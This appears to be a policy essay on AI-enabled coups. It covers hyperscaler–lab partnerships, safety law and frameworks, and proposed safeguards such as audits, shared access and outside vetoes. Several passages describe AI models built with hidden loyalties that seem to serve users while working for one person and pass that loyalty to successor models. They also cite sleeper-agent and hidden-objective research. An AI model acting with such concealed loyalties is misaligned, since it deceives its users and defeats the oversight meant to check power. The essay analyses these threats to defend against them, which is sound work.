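*AI-Enabled Coups* (Davidson, Finnveden and Hadshar, 2025) explains how AI that outperforms the best human experts at strategy, hacking and weapons design could help a small group, or even one person, take over a state. The three wrote it for Forethought, a research organisation that studies the arrival of very capable AI. They think heads of state, military officials and the leaders of AI companies are the most likely to attempt such a coup.

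One mechanism is AI that is loyal to a single leader. This is close to the objection that obedient AI replaces people who might refuse an order, but Davidson and colleagues add a hypothetical case where even a law-abiding AI wouldn't help. A company replaces its senior engineers with an AI that follows any legal instruction. Some engineers want the AI to have ethical limits too, but managers say these would slow the work down. Later, the chief executive tells the AI to make the company's next model secretly favour him, and it does so because no law clearly forbids it.

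A model with a hidden loyalty would seem to serve its users while working for somebody else. Building one today would take a lot of skilled work, and colleagues would probably notice. If AI did the research, one executive could privately tell it to build such a model, and each generation of models could pass the loyalty on to the next until one ran a ministry or an army's drones. Researchers have already trained "sleeper agents", models that misbehave when they see a particular trigger. That's weaker evidence for hidden loyalties than it sounds, because a loyal model would have to pursue a person's interests flexibly in situations nobody had planned for.

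The remaining mechanism, exclusive access, matters most for hyperscalers. Davidson and colleagues start from an estimate that the largest AI company could have chips capable of about 10²³ operations a second by 2030. Estimates for the human brain run from 10¹³ to 10¹⁷. If AI used computing as efficiently as a brain does, the company could run between

10²³ ÷ 10¹⁷ = 1 million and 10²³ ÷ 10¹³ = 10 billion

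copies at human speed. The range is so wide that the calculation is only a rough guide, but even the low end is several times Microsoft's workforce. Davidson also puts the chance at 40% that, in the first four months after AI fully automates AI research, better software alone brings three years' worth of progress at recent rates. If he's right, a company that kept a model private for four months could get very far ahead of everyone else.

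All this requires AI much more capable than any that existed in April 2025, and the two mechanisms based on loyalty also require governments or armies to give it real authority. Davidson and colleagues don't say how many leaders would want to stage a coup.

They also mention, and set aside, a path more like ordinary business, in which a company with a monopoly on the best AI might grow faster than the rest of the economy until it owned most of it. If a company started with 1% of a country's output and grew by 50% a year while everything else grew by 3%, it would pass half in a little over 12 years. No company that large has ever grown so fast for so long, and it would need a lasting monopoly to do it. But it wouldn't have to break a law or use force, so rules against coups wouldn't stop it.

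### A lab's best model on somebody else's chips

Davidson and colleagues write mostly about a single company or government project. In a partnership, the lab has the model and the cloud company has most of the chips, and anyone who wanted an enormous private AI workforce would need both.

Suppose a lab has finished a model that does research better than the lab's staff, and has decided not to release it for a year. The model runs on 10,000 chips in a hyperscaler's data centre. Each token takes 2 × 10¹¹ operations, and each chip performs 10¹⁴ useful operations a second, so a chip can generate 500 tokens a second. If each copy works at 50 tokens a second, a chip can run ten copies, and the lab has 100,000 in total. If the hyperscaler could run the same model on another 90,000 of its own chips, it would have 900,000 copies, nine times as many as the lab.

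Whether it could do this depends on facts that have nothing to do with the model's abilities:

| Fact | The host has little power | The host has a lot of power |
|---|---|---|
| Keys to the encrypted weights | Only the lab holds them | The host's administrators can decrypt and copy the weights |
| Licence | Covers released models only | Covers unreleased models too |
| Versions | The host never gets a version without refusals | The host can run one |
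| Records of use | Both companies keep them | Only the host keeps them |
| Approval for more copies | People at both companies must agree | One executive at the host can decide |

A lab can encrypt its weights in storage, but the chips have to decrypt them to run the model, and on an ordinary machine the cloud company's administrators could then copy them. Some recent chips can prevent the cloud company from reading their memory and send the lab a signed report of what software is running. This makes copying much harder, but the cloud company still has the hardware in its building and can switch it off.

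If the licence gives the host a right to the unreleased model, the host doesn't need to steal it, and the keys become irrelevant. Which version the host received would also matter a great deal. Labs keep versions that don't refuse requests for research, and Davidson and colleagues worry about executives who demand unmonitored access to them.

In 2024 Microsoft promised not to use non-public information from the training or use of other developers' models on Azure to compete with those models, according to Computer Weekly. The promise covers what Microsoft learns as a host, but Microsoft may learn the same things in another way. For instance, if the technical information behind Suleyman's comparison of MAI-Base-2 with OpenAI's models came through the licence, Microsoft was probably allowed to use it.

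Neither company's safety framework would distinguish between the table's two columns, because neither normally covers a hosted model.

The licence terms in Microsoft's October 2025 agreement with OpenAI were fairly close to the right-hand column, although Microsoft's rights to unreleased models may since have ended. The arrangements for keys, records and approvals would determine how dangerous the hosting was, but they are mostly secret, both for that partnership and for Amazon's with Anthropic.

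A partnership can also make abuse harder. A lab's chief executive who wanted to secretly run many copies of the lab's model would have to get the chips from the host, which would see the copies running. Davidson and colleagues recommend "vertical disintegration", meaning different companies should handle different stages of AI, and would discourage AI companies from designing their own chips. Microsoft and Amazon each design chips, run data centres, and train and sell models. By this standard, they are more worrying when they build a frontier model themselves than when they host another company's.

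### What AI safety law requires

The European Union's AI Act defines a systemic risk as one specific to the abilities of the most capable general-purpose models. Its Code of Practice, which Microsoft and Amazon have signed, requires every signatory to assess four such risks, and power concentration isn't one of them. The four are chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons; offensive cyber operations; loss of control; and harmful manipulation.

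Signatories must also look for other systemic risks, including risks to fundamental rights and to society as a whole. The Code's examples appear to include concentration of power. This could bring a company's own power under the Code, because the company has to explain its assessment to the EU's AI Office. But the company first judges whether its model poses such a risk, and the legal definition ties the risk to the model's abilities, so Amazon could fairly argue that its shares in Anthropic don't count because they aren't an ability of any model.

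California's SB 53 is narrower. It defines a catastrophic risk as one that could kill or seriously injure more than 50 people, or cause more than $1 billion of damage, in a single incident. The model must also have given expert help with a weapon of mass destruction, carried out a cyberattack or serious crime without meaningful human oversight, or evaded its developer's or user's control. The definition probably wouldn't cover an executive who used an obedient model to take over a government without bloodshed.

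SB 53 requires large developers to assess catastrophic risks from using their models internally, which Microsoft's and Amazon's frameworks neglect, and to regularly send summaries to the state's emergency services office. The state could fairly easily extend these reports to cover who inside the company has access to the models and what they use them for. The law also protects employees who report serious dangers, and it provides for a public computing cluster, CalCompute, if the state funds it. CalCompute would give researchers an alternative to the hyperscalers, although probably a small one.

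New York's RAISE Act, due to take effect in January 2027, now largely follows California's definition of catastrophic risk. It also appears to require large developers to report their main owners to a new state office. The state would then have a record of Amazon's stake in Anthropic, but not of who can copy a model or cut off its computing power.

### What other developers cover

Microsoft and Amazon are typical in leaving power concentration out of their safety frameworks. METR's *Common Elements of Frontier AI Safety Policies* lists the dangers that twelve companies' frameworks covered in December 2025, and none of the twelve covered it.

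Some frameworks list a broader range of risks than others. Google DeepMind's covers manipulation and misalignment, and Nvidia's and Cohere's include unlawful discrimination, so a framework can cover a social harm that is nothing like a pandemic. But discrimination is much easier to test for than the owner's power. A developer can give a model 1,000 pairs of job applications that differ only in the applicant's name and count how often it prefers one group, but no similar test of a model would show how much power its owner has.

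In the December 2025 edition of its AI Safety Index, the Future of Life Institute graded eight AI developers. Anthropic did best, with a C+. The six areas it graded included governance and accountability, which covers a company's legal structure, but none was specifically about concentrated power. The institute didn't grade Microsoft or Amazon. That's understandable for an index of leading developers, but it means a hyperscaler can own a large part of a company on the list and supply its computing without getting a grade.

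Some labs address power in other documents. OpenAI promised in its 2018 charter to avoid enabling uses of AI that "unduly concentrate power", and Anthropic instructs Claude in its constitution to refuse to help with illegitimate seizures of power. Neither commitment comes with a threshold, a test or a set procedure for outsiders to object, which a safety framework is useful for providing.

### Provisions that would make a difference

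**Limits on internal use.** Davidson and colleagues want companies to log and review how their own staff use powerful models. A version trained not to refuse requests should run only on systems that monitor it, or only with permission from several people, and the controls have to work against senior executives as well as thieves. Microsoft, for example, might require approval from both the security chief and a board member before anyone could start more than 1,000 copies of an unreleased model. Davidson and colleagues would also split training between teams, so that the people who write a model's rules don't prepare its training data or run the training. These measures would slow research, so companies will be tempted to drop them under pressure.

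Auditors checking a model for hidden loyalties need much more than permission to chat with it. In a 2025 experiment that Davidson and colleagues cite, Marks and colleagues trained a model to have a hidden objective and asked several teams to find it. Teams that could see the training data succeeded, and a team that could only question the model failed. Davidson and colleagues would therefore give auditors the training data, the code and the model's internals. They also suggest taking a digital fingerprint of the weights straight after training and storing it in several places. If anyone later changed a single parameter, the fingerprint would no longer match. The fingerprint can't show whether the original model had a hidden loyalty, so it is useful only together with a good audit.

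**Shared access to the best models.** If several groups can use a model, none of them has a decisive advantage. Davidson and colleagues would share different abilities with different people:

- Help with strategy and general intellectual work should go to the public where possible, and otherwise at least to employees, auditors and politicians of all parties.
- Hacking ability should go first to the people who defend critical systems.
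- The ability to do AI research should go to employees and auditors, so that nobody can build a hidden loyalty that the others can't detect.
- Military abilities should stay restricted, with several government bodies overseeing them.

Sharing conflicts with containment, since every extra group with access could cause a leak. The list is a reasonable compromise, but somebody has to decide which kind of ability a model has, and a very general model has all of them.

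Davidson and colleagues also want armed forces to buy AI from several independent providers, so that one company's hidden loyalty can't spread everywhere. The partnerships make this harder, because a defence ministry that bought one system from Microsoft and another from OpenAI might get the same model in both, and one that bought from Amazon and Microsoft could get Claude from each.

**Disclosure of partnership rights.** The ministry would need to know what its suppliers share with each other. Davidson and colleagues want companies to disclose their models' abilities, who uses them and how much computing those users get, but they don't ask for the terms of partnerships. Suleyman has also supported disclosing abilities. According to Herrera's *Microsoft AI chief* (2026), he said coordination between labs would mean telling third parties how capable their models are.

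Nobody seems to have proposed adding partnership rights to a safety framework, although it would be one of the easiest changes to make. One page could cover whether a partner can copy the weights, whether its rights cover unreleased models, who can suspend the computing, and whether either company can delay the other's release. Anthropic's prospectus shows that a company can publish a lot about its contracts while blacking out the prices. A hyperscaler might object that details about keys would help thieves, but it could give those details to a regulator privately.

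The framework would need an outside body that can block a decision. Davidson and colleagues suggest contracts that give both the government and the company a veto over especially dangerous projects or deployments, and regulation that requires approval for some of them. They also want companies to have strong, independent boards. Governments could insist on such terms when they buy AI, without waiting for a new law.

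A government veto is dangerous because heads of state are also among the people who might stage a coup. Davidson and colleagues would spread oversight across the executive, the legislature and expert bodies. It would also help if the outside body could only stop a project, not direct it. Hegseth's attempt to cut Anthropic off shows that even a power to stop things needs to be open to appeal in court.

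Finally, a framework needs a trigger for these provisions. It could combine what a model can do with how few people can use it. For instance, Microsoft would have to notify the outside body and open a model to auditors if it had rated the model high or critical for autonomy and its staff had used it for 30 days while nobody outside the company had access. The numbers are arbitrary, as in any threshold, but outsiders could check afterwards whether the company had kept to them.

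### Whether a safety framework is the right tool

There is a good case for leaving oversight of the owner's power to courts, boards and competition authorities. A court can compel witnesses and a board can dismiss a chief executive, while an assessor can only write a recommendation. A company also writes and interprets its own framework and can change it, so it is odd to rely on the framework to restrain the company. The people who test for bioweapons have no special expertise in share classes, and a document that tries to cover both nerve gas and cloud contracts might cover everything badly.

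This objection is largely right about ownership and contracts. The tightest known limit on Microsoft's AI work was OpenAI's contractual cap on the size of Microsoft's models, which Suleyman described to Fortune (2025) as "a big limitation". Microsoft needed OpenAI's agreement to remove the cap, but it could revise its own safety framework without asking anyone. Limits on what a hyperscaler may own or how many labs it may supply also have to come from governments, because no company will adopt them voluntarily.

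The objection is weaker for unreleased models. A board mostly knows what executives tell it, a court waits for somebody to sue, and a competition authority usually looks for a market. The staff who run the safety tests know about the model first. If their framework required them to report how few people had access, the other institutions would have information to act on.

A framework can also have some legal force, because SB 53 requires large developers to comply with the frameworks they publish, according to the extract in *Common Elements*. California might not be able to enforce a clause about power, since the law is about catastrophic risk, and Microsoft's largest known model is probably well below the law's computing threshold. But legislators could widen this duty more easily than create a new one.

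Davidson and colleagues accept that a determined leader could remove many of these safeguards, but think they would still help. Many people would try to seize power only if they had an easy chance, and the leader's colleagues and other institutions would resist the removal of safeguards. That seems right for rules that several parties must agree to change, but much less convincing for a rule that Microsoft or Amazon can delete by itself. This is why the outside body matters more than the rest of the list.

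The table applies four tests to Suleyman's book and essay and to the three sets of rules, using the current version of each. For the second test, a public promise counts even if no court could enforce it. Press accounts of the draft Code mention no rule on concentrated power, and Hennis notes that Microsoft doesn't intend the Code to replace internal or external governance.

| Text | Names power concentration? | Binds the company's own conduct? | Reaches partnerships? | Lets an outsider intervene? |
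|---|---|---|---|---|
| *The Coming Wave* | Yes, as a danger equal to the spread of power | No | No | Proposes audits, licences and treaties but can't create them |
| *Towards Humanist Superintelligence* | No, apart from a passing mention of market structure | Barely; it states aims without specific limits | No | No; it welcomes oversight but proposes no body |
| Microsoft's *Frontier Governance Framework* | No | Partly; it covers testing, security, release and a promise to pause | Only if Microsoft substantially fine-tunes a partner's model | No; outsiders can test and advise |
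| Amazon's *Frontier Model Safety Framework* | No | Partly; it covers testing, security and release | No | No; outsiders can test and advise |
| Draft *Humanist AI Code of Conduct* | Unclear | Hardly; its rules are for models | No; it excludes hosted models | No; the public could only comment on the draft |
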